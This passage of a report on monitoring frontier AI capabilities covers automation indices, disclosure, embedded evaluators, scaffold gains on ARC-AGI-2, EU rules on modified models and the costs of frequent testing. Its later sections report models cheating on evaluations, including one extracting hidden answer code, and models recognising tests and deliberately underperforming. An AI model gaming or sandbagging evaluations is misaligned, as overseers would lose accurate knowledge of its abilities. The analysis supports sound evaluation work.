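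Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, measures this middle ground using a scale from Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) argued that forecasters relied too much on trends that were easy to measure, instead of on how close AI was to doing AI research. The title refers to O\*NET, a US government database that breaks jobs down into tasks. Epoch AI divided a frontier company's research into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far AI could automate it.

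At level 0 on Anthropic's version of the scale, AI has no part in a task. In *AI is now building AI*, Raj explains the levels that matter most now. At level 3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of the work under close human direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, it works without human involvement.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic built the index:

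1. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026.
2. It organised them into 542 groups at different levels of detail, 378 of them at the most detailed level.
3. Claude investigated how people did each kind of task and how much they used AI.
4. A separate Claude model rated the level of automation.

On the index, Claude was at level 4 for under 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and for 26% in August. In August, more than 90% was at level 3 or higher, and none was at level 5. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the chart goes back to August 2025 and that Anthropic wants other companies to be able to reproduce the method, with outside validation.

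The index can register gains that an ordinary benchmark would miss, because staff use the company's private data, newest scaffolds and best working methods. It also includes messy tasks with no answer that a computer could check. And it can still rise a long way, unlike a saturated benchmark.

But the index measures use, which can change when ability doesn't. If managers told researchers to delegate more work to Claude, the share at level 4 could rise overnight. Conversely, a new model might be able to lead half of the work in its first week, while the index rose over several months as staff learned to trust it. The index is therefore more useful for tracking the effects of AI on research than for detecting a new capability quickly.

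A rise in the index does not show how much faster research has become. Suppose the 26% of work that Claude leads used to take 26% of researchers' time and now takes none, while everything else takes as long as before. Research would then be at most 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The real figure could be lower because people still supervise the work, or higher because Claude also speeds up tasks it only collaborates on.

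Anthropic's reliance on Claude as both investigator and rater is a more serious weakness. Level 3 and level 4 differ in how closely a person directs the work, and records may not show this clearly. Suppose that exactly 90% of the work is at level 3 or higher, and that the rater places a tenth of the true level 3 work at level 4 but makes no mistakes in the other direction. If s is the true share at level 4, then:

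s + 0.1 · (0.9 − s) = 0.26

This gives a true share of about 19% instead of 26%. The same error would have inflated February's figure, which was under 1%, so less than a tenth of the work could have been at level 3 then. A constant error this large is possible only if Claude's role grew extremely fast. An error that changed, for instance because a newer version of Claude took over the rating, would be harder to notice. To check, Anthropic could have people rate a random sample, use another company's model as a second rater, and run any new rater on the old records as well.

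These errors could change the size of the increase, but they are unlikely to explain a rise from under 1% to 26%. The index is good evidence that Claude's part in Anthropic's research grew a lot in six months. It is much weaker evidence for the exact share, so a developer would have to validate the ratings before using a particular value as a trigger.

### What developers could disclose during training

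Anthropic published these figures voluntarily. *When AI Builds AI*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that evidence about automated AI research comes almost entirely from such releases, which are patchy. It recommends collecting existing indicators more systematically and developing new ones. California's law already covers some reporting on internal use, but the public usually can't see how a model's abilities change during training.

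Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, proposes that companies disclose more before a large run begins. The starting point is a commitment that sixteen companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024 to assess risks before and during training, as appropriate. Belfield suggests that they could share:

- when they expect training to start and finish, and how much computation it will use;
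- what kind of data the model will learn from, including any biological sequences;
- how capable they expect the model to be, and whether it will approach a risk threshold;
- how they will monitor its capabilities and risks during training;
- who will evaluate it, with what resources and for how many weeks.

The items are more useful together than separately. A company that planned to use ten times more computation but predicted almost no gain in capability would have to explain the mismatch. Evaluators could use the expected finishing date to reserve time and staff. After training, outsiders could compare the prediction with the results and check whether the evaluators got the weeks of testing they were promised.

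Belfield argues that producing the information should take little extra work, because companies need most of it for their own planning. Secrecy is a harder problem, because training dates and the amount of computation used could help competitors guess a company's costs and release plans, and details of its security could help attackers. Belfield proposes publishing a limited version and giving the rest to trusted bodies such as the company's home government. This would protect more secrets, but the public would have to trust the government to notice a problem and act on it.

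The proposal fits a single large training run better than the way companies now improve models. Reinforcement learning can stop and restart, and several teams may work on copies of the same model, so a disclosure made at the start would soon be out of date. A developer could keep the disclosure useful by publishing the range of scores it expects for the next stage and reporting any result above that range. Outsiders would then learn about unexpectedly high scores without seeing every checkpoint, though they would still rely on the developer to run the tests properly.

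### Embedded evaluators

Outside evaluators who work inside a company could check more than a published summary. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding such evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment, the news agency ANI reported. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access to internal processes, systems and data comparable to that of its own employees, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Raj reports that the evaluators are to verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor important measurements.

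The main advantage of embedding an evaluator would be seeing the tests that a company doesn't publish. Suppose a dangerous model sets off an alarm in 80% of independent test runs, and a developer runs the test three times. There is a 49% chance that at least one run raises no alarm. Someone who receives only that result would think the model was safe, while an evaluator with access to the records would see all three. The evaluator could also check which checkpoint the developer tested, how much effort went into elicitation, and whether anyone changed the alarm level afterwards.

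METR's review of Anthropic's internal data is the clearest example so far of what outside access can add, because it informed the public about the company's stronger unreleased models and its recent pace of improvement. But the review began before the September pledge, so it isn't evidence that evaluators from several organisations now work permanently inside Anthropic. It is less clear what OpenAI has done to carry out its pledge.

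Employee-level access for evaluators also has limits. Employees in different teams see different things, and an evaluator who can read a dashboard may not be able to run a new test on a checkpoint. A company could end the arrangement or restrict what the evaluators publish, and evaluators who work alongside its staff for months may become less willing to criticise them. A useful agreement would specify which models and records the evaluators can see and whom they can tell if the company ignores a warning, and would let them run their own tests. It would also have to include enough organisations to do the work, which is difficult while experienced evaluators are scarce.

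## Gains made by others after release

Evaluators inside a company have access to its unreleased models but can't know what outsiders will build after a release. Better scaffolds, more computation per task and private data can all improve a model's performance without changing its weights. People with the necessary access can also fine-tune a copy. The developer's last evaluation covers these gains only if the evaluators tried similar methods.

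### A third-party system on ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid, and gets two guesses. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, verifies scores on puzzles it keeps private.

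In February 2026, ARC Prize announced a score of 72.9% for a system built by Johan Land, an independent researcher. It was the highest verified score at the time. Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, describes how the system combined three released models without training them further: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a preview version of Google's Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. It works in three steps:

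1. The models make up to 29 separate attempts at a puzzle, 21 by GPT-5.2, seven by Gemini 3 and one by Opus 4.5. Some attempts use the grids as text, some use a picture of them, and some involve writing a program that produces the answer. If the first eight attempts largely agree, the system makes no more.
2. Three copies of GPT-5.2 act as judges. Each reads all the attempts, including their reasoning, and chooses the two answers most likely to be right. A judge can also put together a new answer from parts of several attempts.
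3. An answer gets two points for each judge's first choice and one for each second choice. The system submits the two answers with the most points.

The table compares verified scores from Land's paper and ARC Prize.

| System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro alone | 31% | $0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 alone | 37.6% | $2.40 |
| GPT-5.2 alone, at its highest reasoning setting | 52.9% | $1.90 |
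| GPT-5.2 Pro alone | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with a scaffold by Poetiq, an AI company | 54.0% | $30.57 |
| Land's system | 72.9% | $38.99 |

Land's system cost about 20 times as much per puzzle as GPT-5.2 alone and scored 20 percentage points higher. The abstract of Land's paper attributes the 54.0% score to a "standalone" Gemini 3 Pro, but the paper's table lists it under Poetiq's scaffolded system.

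Much of the value came from choosing well between the attempts. On the public puzzles, the system solved 128 of 167 test grids, eight more than it would have solved by submitting the most common answers. In another 17 cases, at least one attempt was right but the judges did not choose it. A better method of choosing could have raised the total to 145, or 87%, using the same attempts. Land published the full record of this run, so others can look for such a method without running the models again.

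Land also found that detailed instructions on how to reason made the models worse at the hardest puzzles. An evaluator who writes careful step-by-step prompts could therefore underestimate a model, at least on problems like these. The official score comes from only a single run on one kind of puzzle, but it shows how much one person could improve models that three large companies had already tested and released.

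### Watching for new methods

Goemans and colleagues suggest watching public sources for such gains, including research papers, GitHub, social media and leaderboards for AI agents, such as GAIA and the hacking benchmark Cybench. For each promising result, a developer would need to record the exact model, scaffold, computing budget and tasks. Otherwise, it could mistake a gain from a scaffold for an ability of the model alone, as with the 54.0% score above.

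Leaderboards can report gains late. Land submitted the system on December 15, 2025, and ARC Prize announced the verified score 50 days later. Leaderboards also miss systems that people keep secret. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and used it for espionage. Developers can learn about such systems by monitoring their own services and by sharing information about attackers with other companies.

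Sharing findings is useful because a scaffold built for one model often works on others. Poetiq reported that its scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.5 to about the same accuracy as Gemini 3 Pro, at roughly twice the cost. The company later ran it on GPT-5.2 with no model-specific changes and reported a score of 75%, though not from ARC Prize's official test, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*. Still, a developer that sees a competitor's model improve this much has good reason to try the scaffold on its own model.

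Government institutes can run tests that companies can't. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers work with national security authorities on evaluations that include restricted data or specially built scaffolds, though they caution that the results may not generalise. Developers would have to share some findings privately, because a public list of the methods that most improve a model's hacking ability would also help attackers.

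No developer can try every new method. Goemans and colleagues describe a shift from asking what a model can do at its best to asking what someone with given resources could get out of it in a given time. For example, a developer worried about small criminal groups might assume that they have $10,000 and a month. It should soon test a free scaffold that costs $40 per task to run, but one that needs a million dollars of computation can wait, unless the developer is also worried about governments.

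### Re-testing with the weights fixed

A re-test should show how much a new method adds to an old model. The developer therefore has to keep the weights fixed and change one part of the method at a time:

1. Save the exact model version, along with the original tasks, scaffold, prompts, computing budget and scoring rule.
2. Run the original method again. If the score has changed by more than chance would explain, find out why before going further.
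3. Run the original scaffold with the new method's larger budget, for example by letting the model make more attempts.
4. Run the new scaffold with that same budget, and compare the results task by task.
5. Repeat the comparison on tasks that the scaffold's builder has never seen, since people often tune a scaffold to a public benchmark.
6. Compare the gain with the allowance for better elicitation in the model's safety buffer, and start a full evaluation if the gain has used up much of it.

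Suppose a model scored 41% at release and scores 40% when the developer repeats the original method. It scores 48% with a larger compute budget, and 60% with the new scaffold as well. The new method adds 20 points, of which 8 come from extra computation and 12 from the scaffold. If the gain on unseen tasks is only 5 points, most of the improvement was specific to the benchmark.

The closest published case is the test of Poetiq's scaffold. ARC Prize (2025) verified the result and reported that the scaffold raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% and its cost from $0.81 to about $31 per puzzle. On 120 private puzzles, the standard error of this difference is about 6 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain a 23-point gain. But ARC Prize did not report a run of the original method with the larger budget, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from spending 38 times as much.

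METR's experiment with GPT-4, described earlier, also kept one model fixed while changing its scaffold. Neither study tested a specifically dangerous ability, and neither was run by the model's developer. There is still no good public evidence of developers re-testing their own released models in this way.

### Hosted models and open weights

A hosted model runs on computers that its developer or a partner controls, so the developer can act on a bad re-test result. It can block some requests, limit computation per task, end a fine-tuning service or withdraw the model. For a fair comparison, the developer has to keep a copy of the version it originally tested, even after customers have moved to a newer one.

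Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. This makes some re-tests easier, because independent researchers can run the same files for years without the developer's permission. But the developer can't recall the copies, remove an ability from them or see how people modify them. If a re-test finds a dangerous ability, the developer can still warn governments and the people who defend against attacks that use it, or hold back its next model.

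Goemans and colleagues argue that extra computation narrows the gap between the best models and weaker ones. This makes open-weight models a greater concern, because someone with harmful aims might use one instead of trying to get around the safeguards on a hosted model.

Before releasing weights, a developer can estimate the worst case by having its own specialists act as capable attackers. The specialists use the elicitation methods described earlier, including fine-tuning for the field of concern, with ample computing power. They then compare the result with the developer's capability thresholds.

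As with any elicitation, the estimate is only a lower bound. The safety buffer for an open-weight model therefore has to cover every gain people might find while the model remains useful to an attacker, not just those found before the next test.

A developer might also argue that a release adds little to what people can already do with other open-weight models. This is a reasonable point, but small gains can add up across developers, just as they can across one company's releases. Five successive releases, each 20% more capable than the best open-weight model at the time, would make the best open-weight model about 2.5 times as capable. An absolute threshold avoids this problem because it stays fixed as the available models improve.

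### Who answers for a modified model

In the EU, the rules for a model changed after release depend partly on who changes it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The Commission regards a model as the same model if its original developer improves it after the main pre-training run. For the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, the developer must keep assessing the risks throughout the model's life. The Commission suggests that the developer may combine ongoing measures with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions.

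An outsider who modifies a model takes on a developer's legal duties only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original was in the systemic-risk class, the modified model is too, and the outsider must notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks. The Commission reasons that the original developer could not reasonably have foreseen the effect of such a large modification.

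The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that most fine-tuning will fall below the one-third threshold. An outsider who crosses it must document only the modification. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

A compute threshold can miss the low-compute enhancements described earlier. Suppose a developer used 3 × 10^25 operations to train a model, so that the threshold for a modification is 10^25. Fine-tuning with 0.1% of the original compute, as for Toolformer, would use less than 1/300 of that threshold. The 2.5% used for Orca would be about 1/13 of it. Yet both techniques produced gains on some tests equivalent to training with at least ten times more compute. Land's system involved no training, so no threshold based on training compute could cover it.

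The threshold can also be too strict. Someone might use a third of the original training compute to teach a model several new languages without adding any dangerous ability.

The Commission has a different rule for outsiders who don't know how much compute was used to train the original model and can't estimate it. For models in the systemic-risk class, their threshold is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. If the original training took 3 × 10^26 operations, that threshold is about 1% of the total. An outsider who knew the total could use about 30 times as much compute before taking on the same duties. The amount of compute an outsider can use without taking on those duties may therefore depend on what the original developer has disclosed.

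Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, says the underlying problem is the assumption that progress comes mainly from larger pre-training runs. When that was true, a compute threshold let regulators focus on a few large companies whose plans they could roughly predict. As other techniques become more important, the threshold covers less of the progress. Caputo also argues that the AI Act's focus on "models" fits poorly with risks that come from the systems and agents people build around them.

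The compute threshold is practical because a modifier can usually calculate how much compute it used, whereas proving a change harmless could require an expensive evaluation. The Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy for capability and may revise its approach. It expected few modifications to reach the threshold in 2025.

A better safety rule would also consider measured gains. Goemans and colleagues argue that a third party that builds a system much more capable than the underlying model is best placed to take at least some of the responsibility. It could evaluate its system, much as model developers do now. But thousands of companies build on these models, and it is hard to identify the few whose systems are dangerously more capable. Product liability and consumer protection laws may already apply to these companies.

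For now, the original developer is often the only party with both the duty and the expertise to test a model. But under the EU's code of practice, its duty to reassess a model after an outside change begins only when it learns of the change. The duty therefore works best if the developer also has to watch for new scaffolds.

### The base model as the limit

Critics object that scaffolds don't change the risk much because the underlying model still limits what they can achieve. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that many of the best-known systems were built on models at or near the frontier. If that is generally true, a developer that tests its strongest models well has already dealt with most of the danger.

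The ARC-AGI-2 results partly support this objection. On 21 of the 167 public test grids, all 29 attempts in Land's system were wrong, so the judges had no correct answer to choose. Land notes that newer models soon narrowed the gap with the system at a fraction of its cost. ARC Prize found that such scaffolds still depend on the model's knowledge of the subject, and that the ones it had seen were each specific to one field.

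Goemans and colleagues reply that scaffolds and extra computation raise the capability that ordinary users can reach, so more people could do something dangerous even if the highest capability stays the same. They want to add to the testing of models, not replace it. The results support this reply too. Poetiq's scaffold took Gemini 3 Pro from 22 points behind GPT-5.2 without a scaffold to slightly ahead of it. An enhancement can therefore give someone with a weaker model an ability that seemed to require a stronger one.

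Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different dangers. The base model probably matters most for the hardest attacks, which only the best models could support. The number of people who can reach a given level of capability matters more for thresholds about helping people with little training, and a developer has to consider what older and weaker models can do with new scaffolds.

### Models that learn during use

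All of these re-tests assume that the weights stay the same, which would not be true of a model that learned continually from its users. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the example of a coding assistant whose weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. After six months of work with security researchers, its weights might contain much more knowledge about exploiting software flaws than they did when evaluators tested it, although nobody had planned this.

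Many current assistants can remember a user's name or look up a document without changing their weights, and the developer can delete the stored information. Something a model has learned in its weights is much harder to remove. This kind of learning could also weaken the model's safeguards. If users often have a legitimate reason to object to a refusal, the model might gradually learn to give in to everyone who objects.

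Test-time training, in which a system adjusts a model's weights to the problem in front of it, is already a limited form of learning during use. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the top three entries in the 2025 competition showed further progress in this technique and in combining models, and the winner scored 24% on the private puzzles. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative said in January 2026 that continual learning had not arrived at scale for the most advanced models and was probably still some way off.

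One proposed safeguard is a drift bound, which limits how far a model may move from its tested state before a new evaluation begins. Deciding what to measure is difficult because a small change in the weights can produce a large gain, as cheap fine-tuning shows. A limit on the size of the change could therefore miss a dangerous change. Frequent screening tests of the model's abilities would be more reliable. Another proposal is to keep detailed logs of what the model learned, which would help evaluators trace an unexpected gain.

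Another problem is that a model that is still learning might learn to recognise and pass the tests. A developer could avoid this by testing a saved copy and then discarding it, so that nothing from the test reached the version in use. But testing a copy with learning switched off would show only what the model could do at that moment, so evaluators would also need to let another copy practise a dangerous task for a few days and measure how quickly it improved.

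If a model learned separately for each customer, there would be no single version to test. Suppose 10,000 customers each have their own version, and evaluators test a random 300 and find none above a danger threshold. If 1% of all versions were above it, the chance of this result would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The evaluators could be fairly confident that fewer than 1% were dangerous, but nearly 100 versions still could be. They would do better to test more of the versions that had learned from relevant material, such as those used by security firms or biology laboratories.

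## The costs and side effects of testing more often

The argument for continuous monitoring has four premises:

1. A model's capabilities can change materially between scheduled tests.
2. Cheap tests can detect the change.
3. A developer that learns of the change earlier can act earlier.
4. The frequent tests don't weaken the deeper ones.

Capabilities can change between tests because post-training enhancements can improve a model as much as a severalfold increase in training compute would. A cheap test with enough questions can detect a gain of a few points in the abilities it covers. Whether the developer then acts sooner, and whether the extra testing takes resources away from deeper tests, depends on how it organises its testing.

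### Average detection delay

A safety buffer has to cover the worst case, which is seven months if a developer starts a month-long test every six months. The average delay is a better measure of what monitoring would gain. If a model is equally likely to cross a threshold at any point between two tests, it crosses halfway through the interval on average. With T months between the starts of tests that each take L months:

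average delay = T/2 + L

For the six-month schedule, this gives 3 + 1, or four months.

A two-stage design uses a frequent screening test to decide when to start a full evaluation. If the developer screens once every w weeks and each screen has a probability p of catching a model that has crossed the threshold, then, with L now also in weeks:

average delay = w · (1/p − 1/2) + L

On average, the first screen comes half an interval after a model crosses a capability threshold, and missed detections add another (1 − p)/p intervals, where p is the probability that a screen detects the crossing. If screens run weekly and detect a crossing 80% of the time, and the follow-up takes a month, the average delay is about five weeks.

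The full follow-up evaluation takes up nearly all of that time. Screening daily instead of weekly would save less than five days, while halving the follow-up would save about two weeks. A developer that already screens weekly should therefore focus on speeding up its full evaluations.

The calculation assumes that a screen that misses a crossing one week has the same 80% chance of catching it the next. But a screen that doesn't test the relevant ability will miss the crossing every week. If the screen catches 80% of crossings the first time and never catches the rest, the average delay is about seven weeks, as long as the developer keeps its six-monthly evaluations. Without them, a fifth of crossings could go unnoticed indefinitely.

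### When false alarms cost too much

Each false alarm takes up evaluators who could be doing something else. Suppose that one team handles every full evaluation, can run only one at a time and needs a month for each. If it keeps its two scheduled evaluations a year and the weekly screen has a false-alarm rate of a, the number of full evaluations a year is:

N = 2 + 52a

The team is then busy for a share ρ = N/12 of the year, so a real alarm may have to wait. If alarms come at random times, a standard formula for queues gives the average wait:

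average wait = L · ρ / (2(1 − ρ))

The table adds this wait to the five weeks. The last column shows the result if the developer dropped the screen and ran the same number of full evaluations at even intervals.

| Weekly false-alarm rate | Full evaluations a year | Average delay with the screen | Average delay without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.5 | 5.7 weeks | 14.7 weeks |
| 5% | 4.6 | 6.4 weeks | 10.0 weeks |
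| 10% | 7.2 | 8.4 weeks | 8.0 weeks |
| 15% | 9.8 | 14.8 weeks | 7.0 weeks |
| 20% | 12.4 | The queue never clears | 6.5 weeks, with 12 evaluations |

Once the false-alarm rate exceeds roughly 10% a week, the developer would find crossings sooner by running full evaluations about every seven weeks than by using the two-stage design. A developer that screens for five separate abilities reaches that point at a false-alarm rate of about 2% per test. These figures depend on the assumptions, and a team that could investigate several alarms in one evaluation could tolerate more of them.

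A strict alarm limit is usually better than a sensitive one, because missing a crossing adds a week's delay while a false alarm takes up a month of the team's work. For a screen with a 10% false-alarm rate that catches a crossing 80% of the time, raising the alarm limit until the false-alarm rate falls to 1% would reduce the chance of catching the crossing in any one week to about 42%. The average delay would still fall from 8.4 weeks to 6.8, because the team would usually be free when the real alarm came.

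### From an alarm to a decision

A dangerous model stays dangerous until someone acts, so the period of risk is the detection delay plus the response time. If new safeguards take three months to build, cutting the detection delay from four months to five weeks shortens the period of risk by about 40%, from seven months to just over four. If the developer can restrict access to the model within a day, the same cut shortens it by about 70%. Monitoring is therefore worth more to a developer that has prepared its response.

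The developer can also respond before the follow-up ends. On average, the screen in the example sets off an alarm within a week of the crossing. OpenAI restricted internal work with Astra while it was still testing the model. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers put in place safeguards sufficient for any likely result, then finish detailed tests while a limited group uses the model. The Forum cautions that being able to reverse a deployment helps mainly with risks that grow gradually, and much less with sudden, severe harm.

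Learning about a capability gain earlier is of little use if the people who learn of it can't act on it. Outside evaluators are in a particularly weak position because companies give them access voluntarily. "You have to stay on their good side," former METR researcher Lawrence Chan said in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, July 2026).

### Evidence that takes months to collect

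Some of the most useful evidence about danger comes from studies that nobody could repeat every week. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with difficult laboratory work. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half, chosen at random, could use the internet but not AI. The others could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

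Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. It also generally got further through the steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6.

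The low completion rates made the trial less informative than expected. Its designers had planned for about 19% of participants to succeed without AI and 40% with it. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the sample-size formula given earlier, detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% with 80% power would take about 320 people in each group.

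Even the smaller trial took eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions and about 22,600 hours of participants' time. GPT-5 came out two weeks before the trial ended, and the results appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session. A company deciding that month whether to release a model had laboratory evidence only about older models.

The trial is still valuable because it corrects what a cheap test would suggest. By mid-2025, the best models were beating experts on some biology benchmarks, so a screen based on those benchmarks could well have raised concern. But in the laboratory, novices struggled to get accurate answers for one of the harder tasks, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. However, Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The participants had only four hours of training in AI use, and a skilled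 user with a good scaffold might get much more out of the same models.

Expert red-teaming is quicker, but it also requires specialists, who are scarce. They probe a model by hand and follow up on its answers, which a fixed list of questions doesn't allow. Ten specialists who each spent two weeks on a model would use 20 weeks of expert time, which is reasonable before a major release but not for every checkpoint.

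Long tasks for testing AI agents are expensive to prepare. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a personal essay by a METR researcher, estimates the cost of adding 50 tasks that each take a person 32 hours. Having two specialists do each task to establish how long it takes would require 3,200 hours of work and could easily cost over $1 million, excluding the work of writing the tasks. Developers can then test many models on the same tasks, but models may master them before the tasks are finished. The essay predicts that, at the current pace, no benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous capabilities by mid-2027.

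Tests of advanced hacking can also be expensive to build. Chris Canal, the head of the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that someone had asked the company to build a test in which models exploit serious software flaws that nobody has published. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million. Each flaw would also lose much of its value as a test once it became public.

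### Too few evaluators

Frequent tests take staff time away from deeper ones. Anthropic found that its three-month testing interval pushed its teams to put frequency ahead of thoroughness. Outside evaluators have even less time. Some told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. They often share a single connection to the model with other testers and soon reach its usage limit. Under these conditions, even skilled evaluators may be unable to test a model thoroughly on long tasks.

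Independent coverage of new models has gaps. In November 2026, METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* listed nine evaluation reports from 2025 but only two from 2026, on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. The June report followed seven months without one, and none covered GPT-6 Astra. The list understates METR's work, because METR also measured other models' time horizons and completed two broader risk assessments in 2026. Other organisations may have tested the missing models. Still, most new models had no detailed public report from METR.

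More money and staff would help. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions strong interest from job candidates, generous donors and several new hires. But one growing organisation won't be enough. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes a security consultant, Jacob Krell, who thinks the six METR researchers embedded at Anthropic are far too few to audit a company of that kind. Models can't yet make up for the shortage of staff either. Newsroom America reported that METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by models useful.

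A developer can protect the deeper tests by giving them their own staff and budget. If the people who run laboratory studies also have to investigate every weekly alarm, the alarms will tend to displace the studies because they are more urgent. Automated screens should also need very little attention when nothing has changed.

### Fitting to the test

A weekly test gives a model the same questions each time, and those questions can end up in training data if someone later trains on saved transcripts. Engineers can also fit a model to a test without training on its questions, by repeatedly keeping whichever checkpoint or training method scores best. After enough rounds, the score may rise much more than the ability it is supposed to measure.

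The usual remedy is a held-out set of questions that the model's developers never see and the evaluators rarely use. A much smaller gain on these questions than on the weekly test suggests that the model has mostly improved at the test itself. The evaluators can use the held-out set to check alarms, but each use makes it a little less secure. With weekly tests and a 5% false-alarm rate, they would need it two or three times a year for false alarms alone.

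Keeping most of the test questions and replacing some each month is more practical than using new ones every week, which would take more than 16,000 questions in half a year for a 625-question test. The unchanged questions make it easier to compare results from week to week, and the new ones show whether the model has merely learned the old ones.

A comment on *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* suggests testing several models at the same time on each new batch of unsolved problems. The comparison would be fair because none of the models could have seen the answers. This works best in mathematics and similar fields, where experts can reliably check a new answer. Evaluators testing whether a model can help with biological weapons have few unsolved problems they can safely use.

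Models can also raise their scores by cheating. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. An automated weekly screen is especially vulnerable because nobody may read the transcripts. Evaluators should therefore read a sample of transcripts from every run, and a larger sample after an unexpected rise in scores, before starting a month-long investigation.

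### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell it is being tested might behave differently than in normal use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers have observed this ability in open-weight and proprietary models and that it seems to grow with model size. In one case, an outside evaluator declined to assess whether a model was misaligned because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

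A model that recognises a test doesn't always behave differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. Most of this research concerns models' behaviour rather than their capabilities. For capability monitoring, the main danger is that a model recognises a dangerous task as a test and deliberately does badly, in which case flat weekly scores would be falsely reassuring.

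More frequent testing could make models better at recognizing tests if transcripts with a distinctive format enter the training data. Evaluators can reduce this risk by keeping transcripts out of training, varying the format and basing tasks on real work. If they can access a model's internal workings, they can also try to suppress its recognition of the test. Hua and colleagues did this with a model they had trained to behave differently in tests, and it then behaved as it did with real users. If a model's score rises sharply when this is done, its ordinary weekly scores have probably been too low.

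### Alarms that people ignore

If most alarms are false, staff may stop taking them seriously and doubt the real ones too. If a model crosses a threshold once in two years of weekly tests, a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about five false alarms in that time, so only about one alarm in six would be real. With a 1% rate, about half would be real.

A strict alarm limit helps, as does confirming each alarm with a second test on new questions before calling in the full team. The developer should also decide in advance what happens after an alarm, for instance that nobody new gets access to the model until the second test is complete. Dismissing an alarm should require a written reason approved by someone who isn't responsible for the release.

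Preregistration, or writing down the method and scoring rules before a test, makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers preregister their tests, but notes that evaluators often discover flaws in a test only while running it. A sensible rule would let evaluators correct a flaw as long as they also report the result under the original plan.

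Tests of dangerous skills also carry risks, so a developer should not run them more often than it can securely.

### Dated reports and streams of scores

A report on a fixed model at a stated time gives outsiders something definite to check. For example, METR could challenge Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report because it made a specific claim about Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers four companies over a stated period, from February 16 to March 16. A later report can use the same questions to show what has changed.

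A continuous stream of internal scores is harder for outsiders to judge than a periodic evaluation. They may not know which checkpoint, scaffold or questions produced each score, or whether any of these changed between scores. A company can also choose which weeks to show. If an unchanged model takes a 625-question test every week for half a year and its true score is 50%, its highest and lowest scores will typically be about 8 points apart, so the company could make the model appear to have improved or become weaker by showing only those two weeks.

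OpenAI published an internal series of estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026). It estimated that its agents' success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The public can learn more from these figures than from a statement that progress is fast. But OpenAI acknowledges that they give only a partial picture, and outsiders can't rerun the tasks to check them.

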